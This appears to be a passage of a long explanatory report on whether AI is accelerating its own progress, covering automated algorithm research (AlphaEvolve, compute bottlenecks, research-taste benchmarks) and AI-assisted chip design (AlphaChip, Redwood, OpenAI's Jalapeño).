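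| Coding's share of the original time | Overall speed-up if coding is 4 times as fast | Overall speed-up if coding takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 25 per cent | 1.2 times | 1.3 times |
| 50 per cent | 1.6 times | 2 times |
| 75 per cent | 2.3 times | 4 times |
| 90 per cent | 3.1 times | 10 times |

Human review became a bottleneck at Anthropic once Claude produced more code than people could read. The company now has Claude review every proposed change as well. After testing the reviewer on old code, the company estimated that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its chatbot website, which still leaves people a lot to check. Employees also come up with far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue.

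Anthropic argues that progress would keep compounding even if Claude never learned to choose good research directions. By its account, choosing directions is a single-digit percentage of the work, so people who do only that can each steer far more research. Amdahl's law partly supports this, since it allows up to a twentyfold speed-up if people have to do only 5 per cent of the original work. But that calculation counts human hours, and experiments also take time on chips. Anthropic itself argues that large-scale research depends mostly on how many experiments a laboratory can run and how quickly. If so, a laboratory that spends almost no time on coding may still have to wait for its chips to run experiments.

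A rough estimate of the effect on research as a whole can again assume that labour makes up a third of research effort and compute the rest. The survey figures of 1.4, 2 and 4 times would then raise total effort by about 12, 26 and 59 per cent. If the growth rate rose in proportion, a threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency would become a gain of 3.4, 4 or 5.7 times. The first two are within the margin of error of the 2024 estimate, so AI could have sped up algorithmic progress by a quarter without anyone outside the companies being able to tell from the published record.

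### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system built on its Gemini models, shows the algorithm loop more directly because the company measured the savings. Gemini proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting point for more changes. The system needs no human judgement between rounds but works only where a test can score the result.

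In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had improved Google's own computing. It found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in data centres, which recovered an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing resources that would otherwise have gone unused. It also sped up two kernels, which are low-level programs that each carry out one operation on a chip. It sped up a kernel for multiplying large tables of numbers by 23 per cent, which shortened Gemini's training by 1 per cent. It sped up a kernel for attention, the operation by which a model relates the words in a text to one another, by up to 32.5 per cent.

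The difference between 23 and 1 per cent is another example of Amdahl's law, and implies that the kernel accounted for only about a twentieth of the training time. The saving is small compared with the general pace of progress, since algorithmic efficiency, if it triples each year, rises by 1 per cent roughly every three days. But Gemini made its own successors cheaper to train, and engineers got the new kernels in days instead of weeks.

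Google DeepMind's later paper, *AlphaEvolve*, describes the system's use across many fields. General-purpose coding agents can now do similar work, as in Anthropic's test of training code. Cunningham and colleagues report that recent models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem. They also warn that agents working alone may soon run out of easy gains, as many people have informally observed. A saving of 1 per cent adds little to the feedback loop unless the system keeps finding more.

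### Google DeepMind's two accounts of its own progress

Google DeepMind has given two accounts of its progress that seem to conflict. In October, its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also found that AI was automating some parts of the work, with people still involved. On 29 November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the company's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

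The October finding came from a laboratory close to the leaders. Mantell and Stewart report that Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and the closest a Gemini model had been to the top since February.

The two accounts partly concern different things. According to Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, Kavukcuoglu used "self-improvement" to mean AI that helps researchers design models, adjust settings, generate training data and find faults, and did not claim that the process runs by itself. Such help can matter a lot without making progress faster than before. Suppose ideas have become harder to find, so that algorithmic efficiency would only have doubled this year without AI, but with AI it tripled as usual. AI would then account for more than a third of the year's progress, measured in doublings, even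 though the pace had not changed.

Timing could also explain some of the difference. Google released three more versions of Gemini 4 after Argon, the last on 18 November, and the October report could not have taken them into account. But quicker releases do not necessarily mean quicker progress. The four versions made different trade-offs between speed and depth, so the company may partly have been filling out a range of products. Timing also cannot explain the difference over Argon, because the October report was about that model and Kavukcuoglu credited self-improvement with the whole run of releases, including Argon.

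The setting may have influenced the emphasis, since a large acceleration counts as a risk in a safety report but as an achievement in a newspaper interview about a run of successful releases. The statements are compatible if Kavukcuoglu meant that AI now does an important share of the work. If he meant that it has clearly sped up progress, they conflict, unless a great deal changed within weeks. The October finding is the better guide for now, because the report addressed overall acceleration directly, while press accounts of the interview give no figure for how much faster the research has become.

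## What could limit automated research on algorithms?

Google DeepMind's October report found no clear speed-up in the company's research, although AI writes most of its code. One possible reason is that programming was never the main constraint. Several other limits could keep the algorithm loop slow even if AI did all the work people now do.

### Experiments need chips

Suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers and enough chips for 100 experiments a week. AI then gives it the equivalent of 1,000 researchers, but no more chips. If researchers and chips are *substitutes*, the larger staff can make up for the lack of experiments by planning each test more carefully, dropping the hopeless ones and learning more from small trials. If they are *complements*, neither is much use without the other, and most of the new researchers have to wait for chips.

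Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which here is the percentage by which a laboratory increases its compute per researcher when wages rise by one per cent relative to the price of compute. Labour and compute are substitutes if the elasticity is above one and complements if it is below one. The table assumes, as before, that labour starts out as a third of research effort and compute as the rest.

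| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort with 10 times the researchers | Research effort with 1,000 times the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 times | 1 times |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 1.5 times |
| 1 | 2.2 times | 10 times |
| 2.58 | 3.2 times | about 170 times |

If the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power is below one, adding AI researchers to a fixed stock of chips can raise total research effort only up to a ceiling. AI's improvement of its own algorithms can then accelerate only if new ideas get easier to find.

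Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. Over the decade, compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. Comparing these two trends directly gave an elasticity of 2.58, which makes compute and researchers strong substitutes.

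Whitfill and Wu then replaced raw compute in their analysis with the number of close-to-full-size experiments a company could run. Leading models have grown, so each such experiment needs much more compute than it used to. Each had become more expensive relative to wages, even though compute itself had become cheaper. With this measure, they estimated an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

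Neither figure deserves much weight. The first falls from above one to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate chip prices differently. The second depends on how many experiments each company could run, which they had no data on. They assumed that every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training, a ratio that comes from a press report about OpenAI in 2024.

Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate by Epoch AI for the same company and year, which puts experiments at about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute and final training runs at only 10 per cent. The estimates may differ partly because Epoch AI counts all training that did not directly produce a released model as experimental. If the ratio were wrong by the same factor every year, this would have little effect on Whitfill and Wu's results, but a ratio that changed over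 the decade could distort both, especially the second.

*LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* (2025) argues that even a company that spends nine tenths of its research compute on experiments might manage with fewer if it chose them better. Research taste, the skill of choosing which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing, multiplies what a laboratory can learn from its compute, because someone who picks the right experiment first doesn't have to run the others. A laboratory can also test ideas on small models. If a test with a thousandth of the compute reliably predicted the full-scale result, the laboratory could run a thousand such tests with the compute needed for one at full scale.

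### Gains that appear only at large scale

Small tests may not be that reliable. According to the 2024 estimate behind the usual threefold yearly gain, language-model training became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain this gain. They trained small models with and without the period's main inventions and measured how much compute each invention saved. Most cut the compute needed by less than half. Together they made training 7.9 times as efficient as with the LSTM, the standard design before 2017. Multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7 times, but the improvements partly overlapped. The total stayed below 100 times even when the researchers included published estimates for changes they had not tested, such as better data.

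To find the missing gains, the researchers trained models of different sizes. The transformer, the design behind today's leading language models, had a larger efficiency advantage over the LSTM as compute increased. It was 7.9 times as efficient at reaching an easy target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one. Extrapolating this trend to the largest training runs of 2023 gives a 352-fold efficiency gain from switching to early transformers. A better rule for dividing compute between bigger models and more data, which also helps more at large scale, contributed another factor of 3.7. All the other changes together contributed a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360-fold, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88 per cent of the doublings in efficiency.

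Part of this progress may simply reflect the growth in chips. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical developer that trains the same kind of modern model with more compute each year and invents nothing. Its algorithms would appear to improve by about 63 per cent a year when measured against the LSTM, but not at all when measured against an ordinary transformer. If the supply of chips stopped growing, this part of the measured progress would stop too. For a developer working at a very small scale, the whole decade of better algorithms may have brought only a 20-fold gain, less than that from better hardware.

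Scale dependence also makes good ideas harder to recognise. A method that saves little compute in a small test, or even wastes some, could turn out to be as important as the transformer. AI researchers with few chips might propose such a method and then discard it.

The figures for 2023 are extrapolated far beyond the experiments, whose largest model had 29 million parameters. The two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain if the assumed difference between the designs' trends is a quarter larger or smaller. But the reconstruction falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. It also ends before reasoning models arrived, so it may describe current research less well.

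Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that growing compute may be the reason researchers found methods that work at large scale. Laboratories that expected more chips every year had little reason to look for ways to make the best use of a fixed number. Academic groups, which have few chips, already do some of this work, and automated researchers with similarly few chips could do much more. Nobody knows how many such improvements exist, so a halt in chip growth might slow algorithmic progress temporarily or permanently.

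### How many researchers can work at once?

Some delays would remain even if chips were plentiful. Doubling the number of research teams may not double the number of discoveries, because two teams may make the same one. Jones's equation accounts for this duplication through the exponent λ, but it sets no limit on the speed of research. If λ is 0.5, 10,000 times as many researchers make progress 100 times as fast, and a million times as many make it 1,000 times as fast.

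Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds this implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test several rounds of changes, one after another. Trammell therefore caps research effort at the number of researchers that existing tools can usefully coordinate. If the tools can coordinate only 100 times as many researchers as today, then in the example above progress is 10 times as fast, and any further researchers add nothing.

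The outcome then depends on how quickly the ceiling rises. If it keeps up with the number of AI researchers, the standard models still hold. If it rises more slowly than that, but faster than the technology improves, it would delay an explosion without preventing it. If it rises only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation makes progress faster but does not keep accelerating it.

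One limit is that some experiments have steps that must happen in order. If a full training run takes three months and each run builds on the results of the last, a laboratory can complete only four a year, however many researchers it has. More chips allow more runs at the same time, but Trammell expects that shortening each run will take better technology, such as faster chips. The other limit is coordination, because a million AI researchers have to avoid repeating one another's work, learn from one another's results and divide themselves sensibly among the promising directions.

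Automated researchers should be easier to coordinate than people. A new copy starts with everything the original knows, can read all the code and experiment logs, and presumably won't leave to found a competitor. Trammell expects a large one-time gain from this easier coordination. But copies of one model share its blind spots, and Trammell suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

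Hardly anyone has measured where the ceiling lies. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large teams of AI agents the same problem and the same amount of time, to see when adding agents stops helping. Until someone does this, the argument is mainly a reason to distrust forecasts that assume adding researchers will always help.

### Choosing experiments and choosing problems

Better research taste would ease several of these limits, since a laboratory that needs fewer experiments needs fewer chips and rounds of testing. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured one part of research taste, which is how well a model designs experiments and interprets the results for a given problem. The same second AI wrote and ran the code for every participant, to keep programming skill out of the comparison.

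The test has eight tasks, each with one chip and 40 hours of computing time. Jaffe and Sherburn keep these tasks secret, but they published one they had not used. That task is to choose the best 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words) for training a small model from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages. They recruited 24 experts, many with recent experience at companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and took the best human attempt at each task as the standard. If the expert needs 40 hours of computing to reach a score and an AI model needs 20, the AI model is twice as efficient.

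Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts' best attempts (uncertainty range 1.15 to 4.37), and each of its attempts cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's. This efficiency has doubled about every three months among leading models since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. AI can already offset a shortage of chips, at least on tasks of this kind.

Jaffe and Sherburn also applied the trend to the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, which did not include research taste. If AI directed every experiment and no money went to human researchers, the acceleration in progress would sustain itself under most plausible values. If people still accounted for a third of research spending, the acceleration would not sustain itself once experiments took up more than about 30 per cent, and on the OpenAI figures they probably do.

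On TasteVal, models reach a given score much sooner than they used to, but the quality of their final results relative to the experts' has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Real research also seldom comes with a clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. The experts had seen the rule, which put the model at a disadvantage, and with only four tasks the drop could be due to chance. None of the 540 model submissions they examined contained a component that was new to the research literature, but neither did the experts' submissions, so the tasks may not have required one.

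TasteVal gives every participant the problem, but researchers also have to decide which problems are worth their time. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) came closer to testing this in *TASTE*, a separate test that asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers on 60 per cent of 92 pairs, whereas Baig and colleagues estimate that another human researcher would agree on 77 per cent. Most models scored close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents.

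The human figure somewhat overstates researchers' ability, because the final test includes only pairs with clearly different scores from researchers who felt confident after discussing the proposals. Before the discussion, researchers agreed with one another only 53 per cent of the time. TASTE also scores models on agreement with experts, while TasteVal scores them on results, so a model would lose marks on TASTE for correctly disagreeing with the experts.

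A small trial by Kirgis and colleagues, described in MINT's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), avoids that problem by having agents do the research. The agents had six days, thousands of dollars' worth of compute and the central questions from two unpublished papers. They completed the engineering without help, but the original researchers scored the agents' work 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. Kirgis and colleagues blamed the agents' poor judgement, saying they misjudged what would be good enough to publish, were bad at abandoning failed approaches and responded unimaginatively to flaws in the research design.

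Two cases are weak evidence, but together with the other tests they suggest that AI is already very good at finding the next experiment when the goal is clear, and much weaker at setting the goal or noticing that it needs to change. People would then still have the important job of setting and revising goals, but this need not slow the rest of the work if a few people can do it for a great many agents.

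### Low ceilings and narrow gains

AI may also run out of things to improve. For example, the program that already runs at half of a chip's maximum speed can become at most twice as fast. Even if doubling the speed of such programs halved the cost of a whole training run, this one-time gain would equal less than eight months of progress at the usual rate of a threefold improvement per year.

A growth spurt can also end without a hard ceiling if AI improves only one of two processes that training requires. Suppose each process uses half of the compute. Making the first ten times as efficient makes training overall 1.8 times as efficient, but another tenfold improvement raises that only to 1.98 times. The spurt then ends unless AI also starts to improve the second process. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, as in making finished models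 cheaper to run, and to help less with new model designs, which take many resources to test.

In a METR experiment, AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Human contributors cost more, at roughly $2,500 for each 1 per cent of extra speed, but their returns diminished much more slowly. The agents' results come from a single run, and newer models may get further before their progress levels off.

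Automated research on algorithms needs only the narrow abilities that improve algorithms, so it could keep accelerating while AI's broader abilities improved no faster than before. Judgement in work where results are hard to check might be one of these, perhaps because suitable training data are scarce. A laboratory could then report very large gains in efficiency while most users noticed cheaper models, better code and more solved mathematics problems, but little change in the rest of their work.

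How long narrow progress could outpace broad progress depends on what the narrow system finds. Narrow progress would stall if further gains required a breakthrough that no quick test can recognise. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that a system built only to do well on benchmarks might discover how to learn from far fewer examples, or how to keep learning while in use. Either discovery could quickly turn narrow progress into broad progress.

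## How much of chip design can AI do?

A shortage of chips for experiments would matter less if each chip did more work, and companies now use AI to design better chips as well as better algorithms. Many steps in chip design have automatic checks, and AI has done best in algorithm research when its work can be checked automatically. But some checks take days, and an undetected mistake can cost millions of dollars.

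### From specification to tape-out

Design starts with the architecture. Engineers decide what the chip must do, how fast it must do it and how much power it can use, and divide it into parts such as memory and arithmetic units. They then describe each part in code, often in a language called Verilog. The code specifies which values the circuit stores and how they change at each tick of its clock.

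Verification is the search for errors in that code. Engineers can't try every input. Even a circuit that adds two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion inputs, and checking a billion of them a second would take almost 600 years. Engineers simulate a selection of cases instead and measure *coverage*, which is the share of the code, or of a list of important situations, that the tests have exercised. Software can also prove that some properties of a circuit hold for every input.

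In physical layout, engineers use software to turn the code into logic gates, position the components and route the wires between them. If signals arrive too late or the chip needs too much power, the team may have to go back and change the code. In the last step, tape-out, the team sends the finished design to the factory.

Verification and writing the code are the most laborious steps in chip design, according to *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), an industry analysis on the Chinese business site Huxiu.

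| Step | Share of engineering time | What software can check |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Part of the remaining 15 per cent | Estimated speed and power, but not whether anyone will need the chip in two years |
| Circuit code | About 25 per cent | Whether the circuit gives the right outputs in simulation |
| Verification | About 60 per cent | How much the tests cover, and whether certain properties always hold |
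| Physical layout | Part of the remaining 15 per cent | Wire length, timing, power and the factory's rules |

The percentages come from ChipAgents, a start-up that sells AI for these two steps. But Huxiu also cites interviews with experts who say that coding and verification can take 12 to 14 months of a two-year design. If AI eliminated those months, a new design would still take 10 to 12 months, roughly half as long as before.

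Simulation gives an AI system a clear signal to learn from, much as a test suite does for ordinary software. Layout gives a slower signal, because a circuit that looks better when software first converts it into gates may be worse once the wires are in place, and finding out can take days. The final test is the manufactured chip, where an error can delay a product by months and require a second tape-out costing more than ten million dollars.

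### AlphaChip

Google's AlphaChip, the longest-running attempt to use modern AI for chip design, handles one part of physical layout. It places *macros*, large components such as blocks of memory. Good positions keep the wires short and leave space for the far more numerous small gates.

AlphaChip was the first system to treat this as a reinforcement learning problem, according to *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026). It divides the chip's surface into a grid and puts one macro at a time into a free cell. Once all the macros are in place, a second program positions clusters of small gates, treating the wires as springs that pull connected parts together. The layout then receives a cost. With the settings that outside researchers have used, the formula is:

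cost = wire length + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion

Density is how tightly the components are packed, and congestion is how many wires compete for the same space. Wire length is also an estimate, because no wires exist yet. For each connection, the program adds the width and height of the smallest rectangle that contains all the points to be joined. Layouts that do better on these measures earn a higher reward, and training makes the choices that led to them more likely.

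AlphaChip can also learn from one chip to the next. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* explains that before AlphaChip works on a new TPU, Google's own AI chip, it trains on blocks from earlier generations. In 2021 its developers reported in *Nature* that it took less than six hours to produce layouts at least as good as those of human experts on every main measure. Google has used it ever since. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) counts 10 AlphaChip layouts in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p, 25 in the next generation, Trillium, and seven in Axion, a general-purpose processor.

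Other specialists in chip layout doubted the *Nature* results. Igor Markov summed up the case against them in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024). The six hours did not include the time AlphaChip had spent training on 20 other blocks. The results covered only five blocks, all of them Google's own, and Google did not release the blocks or say how skilled the human designers were or how hard they had tried. Markov also thought the method looked weak because it places macros one by one, which is among the simplest approaches, while older programs can move macros again later.

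The most thorough outside test is *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023). Kahng had written the commentary that accompanied the *Nature* paper, and later retracted it. In the first version of the test, AlphaChip did worse than commercial software and simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s. Annealing starts with any layout and makes random changes. It keeps the changes that help and, early on, some that don't, to avoid getting stuck on a mediocre layout.

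Goldie and colleagues replied that the test had put their method at a severe disadvantage. It skipped the practice stage, which they compared to judging a Go program that had never seen a game. It also used a twentieth of the processes that gather experience and half the graphics chips, stopped training too early, and relied on older manufacturing technologies. They added that AlphaChip had beaten two leading commercial programs in a blind test inside Google, by 13 blocks to 4 and by 15 to 1, with a few ties. The software licences prohibit Google from publishing that comparison in full.

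Cheng and colleagues repeated the work with most of these objections in mind and published the results in a journal in 2025. They used the pre-trained model that Google had released in 2024, doubled the recommended amount of training and added designs in 7-nanometre technology. They still used fewer processes to gather experience than Google did, but argued that this only slowed training. The table shows their results for one of the 7-nanometre designs, a four-core processor called BlackParrot.

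| Who or what placed the macros | Cost by AlphaChip's formula | Length of the finished wiring | Total lateness of signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained by Google | 0.91 | 8.9 metres | 1,449 nanoseconds |
| Simulated annealing | 0.81 | 7.3 metres | 425 nanoseconds |
| Human experts | 1.19 | 6.5 metres | 357 nanoseconds |

Lower is better in every column. The human layout has the worst cost but makes the best chip, so the cost formula that AlphaChip learns from is a poor guide to the result engineers want. In a separate check of 30 good layouts, the cost was almost unrelated to how late the signals arrived.

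AlphaChip did better elsewhere. Its signals were less late than annealing's in six of nine combinations of design and technology, though annealing produced shorter wires in seven. Commercial software from Cadence, one of the main suppliers of design tools, produced shorter wires than AlphaChip in all nine. AlphaChip also used 24 times as much computing as annealing on an older version of BlackParrot.

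The dispute remains open because Cheng and colleagues tested the public version of AlphaChip on public designs, while Google's claims concern its own blocks. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no published study in which outsiders had reproduced the *Nature* results. *Nature* investigated the paper and let it stand in 2024 with an addendum. Patrick Madden, another critic, told *Communications of the ACM* that Google could settle the matter by running AlphaChip on the public designs itself.

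Both sides also have interests at stake. Goldie and Mirhoseini have since founded a chip-design company. They say that Markov held a senior post at Synopsys, which sells competing tools, that he had co-written one of the studies he reviewed, and that he disclosed neither fact. The journal has attached an expression of concern to Markov's article while it investigates the disclosures.

Google's continued use of AlphaChip is good evidence that the layouts are fit for production, since the company has little reason to put inferior ones into chips on which it spends billions. The chip-design loop depends instead on whether AI has made the chips better than conventional software would have, and Google's continued use is weaker evidence of that.

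### Writing and checking circuit code

Code is a more promising target than macro placement, because it takes up far more of the engineers' time and language models already write software well. AlphaEvolve, the Google DeepMind system that also found faster kernels and a better scheduling rule for data centres, has contributed to a TPU through code. Google DeepMind (2026) reported in May that the next generation of TPUs would contain a circuit AlphaEvolve had proposed, which chief scientist Jeff Dean called "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that engineers built it into the silicon. The company gave no figure for how much space, time or power the circuit saves. TPU designers now use the system regularly. It also took two days to find better rules for what a fast memory should discard when it is full, a job that had previously taken people months.

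Academic tests show more clearly how AI succeeds at such work. In VerilogEval, a set of short exercises, a model writes a circuit and a simulator marks it. *Verilog-Evolve* (2026) compared models that wrote the code directly with a system that revised its code after simulating the circuit and estimating its size and speed. The system had a higher success rate, even though every method was allowed the same three rounds of five candidates. Adding a library of lessons from earlier exercises raised its success rate by only another two or three percentage points, so most of the benefit came from the automatic checks.

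AI can also write the tests. *VeriSegue* (2026) combines a small model trained by reinforcement learning with a large language model to look for inputs that reach untested parts of a circuit. The small model was trained on one open-source processor and then used on another, CVA6, without retraining. In all five runs, the system covered every situation on the test list within an hour, and its coverage was 24 percentage points higher than an earlier AI method's. It also worked on two AI accelerators. Verification takes most of the labour, so this may be a more useful skill than writing code. However, high coverage does not guarantee a correct circuit, because a test can exercise a faulty part without revealing the fault, and the list may omit the situation in which the chip fails.

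Short exercises are a poor guide to whole chips, where thousands of parts have to work together. Researchers have begun to try larger projects. *CHIA* (2026), a framework for studying AI agents in hardware design, cites two papers by the company Verkor. The first, from March 2026, reports that an agent built a processor that can run the Linux operating system. The second, from May, reports that an agent built an AI accelerator in 80 hours.

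One small design has reached tape-out, the point at which a finished design is sent for manufacture. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one person, working evenings and weekends with a group of AI agents and ordinary consumer products, took a small network from a mathematical theorem to a chip design in five weeks. Software checked formal proofs for the layers in between. The design then joined a community shuttle, a manufacturing run whose cost many small projects share. Comparable chains of proofs for other systems used to take expert teams years. The project shows how cheap a tape-out can now be, but a small circuit on a shared run is very far from an AI chip that can compete with Nvidia's.

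### Redwood

Architect Labs, a start-up that raised $24 million in June 2026, has attempted a design much closer to a commercial AI chip. In late August it announced Redwood, an accelerator for running AI models in robots, drones and other devices with limited power. Two human architects wrote a high-level specification. According to the company's paper, *Redwood* (2026), its AI system then produced the circuit code, tests, formal proofs and the software that runs on the chip in under two weeks, with no human intervention below the specification level.

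The company has not manufactured Redwood. A small version runs on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can rearrange by loading a new configuration. In the project's third week, this prototype began running a 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. That model is tiny by current standards, though the company says the prototype can also run models with several billion parameters.

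A working prototype is much better evidence than a simulation, because the circuit has to run real software. But an FPGA prototype is still a forgiving test, since engineers can correct a mistake by loading a new configuration, and this one's clock runs at only 250 megahertz. The company reports coverage of at least 95 per cent for every block and no hardware faults, but it did part of the checking with its own unpublished software. The AI's listed outputs also do not include a physical layout ready for a factory. The two weeks therefore cover the steps that normally take the most labour, but not the ones with the slowest feedback.

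Architect Labs also claims that Redwood would process 1.75 times as much as Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano while using about half the power, which would make it 3.4 times as efficient. The analyst Jon Peddie writes in *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon* that the project "remains a prototype and a projection". The Jetson figures were measured, but Redwood's are projections of how the prototype would perform if made with Samsung's 8-nanometre process. Such projections can prove wrong once the circuit is laid out, because long wires may slow it down or raise its power use.

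The comparison will also soon be out of date. R&D World reports that Nvidia plans to release a successor to the Jetson in the first half of 2027, with twice the performance of the current, improved model. If Redwood keeps its advantage, it will be because its method is fast. The company says it can change the specification and have a new version running on the FPGA within 48 hours, fully tested except for some whole-chip tests that take longer because of the design software. Architects who can test an idea in two days instead of months can try many more ideas, including ones that fail.

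### Jalapeño

Unlike Redwood, OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, has run AI models in the laboratory. Samples were doing so by June 2026, when OpenAI (2026) and its partner Broadcom announced the chip. OpenAI did the core design and Broadcom supplied expertise in turning it into silicon, according to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026). The chip is for running finished models (inference), not for training new ones.

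OpenAI says the work took nine months from initial design to tape-out, possibly a record for an advanced chip of this kind. Reuters' *Architect Labs raises $24 million to take on Broadcom, Marvell* (2026) puts the usual time for a custom chip at about two years, but the two figures may not count from the same starting point. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), writing for the industry research firm SemiAnalysis, date the start of design work to the middle of 2024 and count about 16 months from the first hiring for the team to tape-out. They still consider that extremely fast, but it would cut the usual time by about a third, rather than by more than half.

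In its statement, OpenAI said only that its models sped up "parts of the design and optimization process". It also credited Broadcom's experience and close cooperation between its own hardware and software teams. According to All About Circuits, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told CNBC that the time the models saved "was very surprising to us". He gave no number in that remark. Tom's Hardware, a technology site, said it was unclear how extensively the companies had used AI.

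According to Huxiu, engineers used the models to explore alternative designs, verify changes sooner and improve the arithmetic circuits. Standard design software still performed the final checks before the design went to the factory. Once the chips came back, the team used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to tune the programs that run on them, and some of its kernels were 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as those written by human experts. This figure is the most specific evidence of AI's contribution, but it concerns software written after people had finished the chip.

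OpenAI invited Shan and colleagues to its laboratories to run their own tests on its Jalapeño chip, and they judged it industry-leading, which is unusual for a company's first chip. Their tests can't show how much of this was due to AI and how much to the engineers, because nobody designed the same chip without AI for comparison.

The dates also limit what Jalapeño can show about current models. Sixteen months from mid-2024 ends in autumn 2025, so the AI that helped before tape-out was at least a year behind the best of late 2026. A company starting a chip design today would have much more capable AI help, but the results would take another year or more to appear.

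### Tool makers, start-ups and missing data

Most AI agents for chip design work through software from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, which together earn more than 90 per cent of the revenue from chip-design tools. Engineers trust these companies' tools because factories have adapted their processes to them. Siemens opened its verification software to coding agents in February 2026. In September, OpenAI and Synopsys announced plans to develop GPT-Synopsys, a model meant to operate Synopsys's tools, read their output and revise a design until it meets its targets. They have not yet published results.

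The start-ups promise more. Ricursive Intelligence, founded by Goldie and Mirhoseini, wants to automate the entire design process, as they explain in *How Ricursive Intelligence's Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future*, an interview with Sequoia Capital, one of their investors. Ricursive raised $300 million in January 2026 at a valuation of $4 billion. Cognichip launched a set of specialised models in September and says they reduce some design work from months to days. Neither firm has yet offered an independent measurement of what its AI can do.

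According to the Redwood paper, which 凤凰网's *一颗完全由AI设计的芯片，全球首款* (2026) reproduces in Chinese, tool makers advertise productivity gains of up to ten times. Yet only 14 per cent of chip projects across the industry work on the first tape-out, the lowest share in almost two decades, and 75 per cent run late. Architect Labs has an interest in making existing methods look bad. Because chips take so long to develop, the figures must also largely describe projects that began before today's agents existed. But they fit the pattern in software, where a large saving on one task often becomes a small saving on the whole project.

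Customers are cautious as well. Huxiu describes a typical trial in which fewer than ten engineers share four or five licences for an AI agent, and the company watches them for a year to a year and a half before deciding whether to expand. This caution is reasonable when one missed error can cost millions, but it slows the adoption of even good tools.

The lack of training data is a longer-lasting obstacle. Language models learned to program from vast amounts of public software, including the corrections people made to it. Advanced chips have no comparable public record, because companies keep most of their designs private, along with their knowledge of which ideas failed and what went wrong after tape-out. Tool makers such as Synopsys have the design software but not this history. Huxiu therefore expects that a model developer may need chip companies as partners, even after striking a deal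 with a tool maker.

The AlphaChip dispute shows how much access to real chip designs matters. Google could pre-train its system on 20 real TPU blocks, and its developers found that pre-training on more blocks produced better layouts. Outside researchers had only a few public designs, so they made variations by flipping the layouts or shifting their connections. A model pre-trained on these variations scored worse on AlphaChip's own formula than the model Google had released. Whoever already designs many chips therefore has an advantage in training AI to design more.

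Developers are trying several ways round the shortage. Cognichip's chief product officer says in Tom's Hardware's *Cognichip reveals how its new AI-assisted program can slash chip design times* that the company has more than ten million training examples, some designed by its engineers and the rest generated. ChipAgents can run its agent on computers that the customer controls, so the customer doesn't have to share its designs, but this makes it harder to pool what the agent learns from different customers. Other start-ups build practice environments in which a model can attempt a design task and have real tools score the result.

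Reinforcement learning should work best for circuit code, where simulation can check a small part quickly. It is much less practical for layout. If one result takes two days, a single copy of the tools produces only about 180 a year, so a company would need to run many copies to gather the thousands of results this training typically requires.

### Has anyone completed the loop?

No chip that AI designed as a whole has yet trained the AI that designs its successor.

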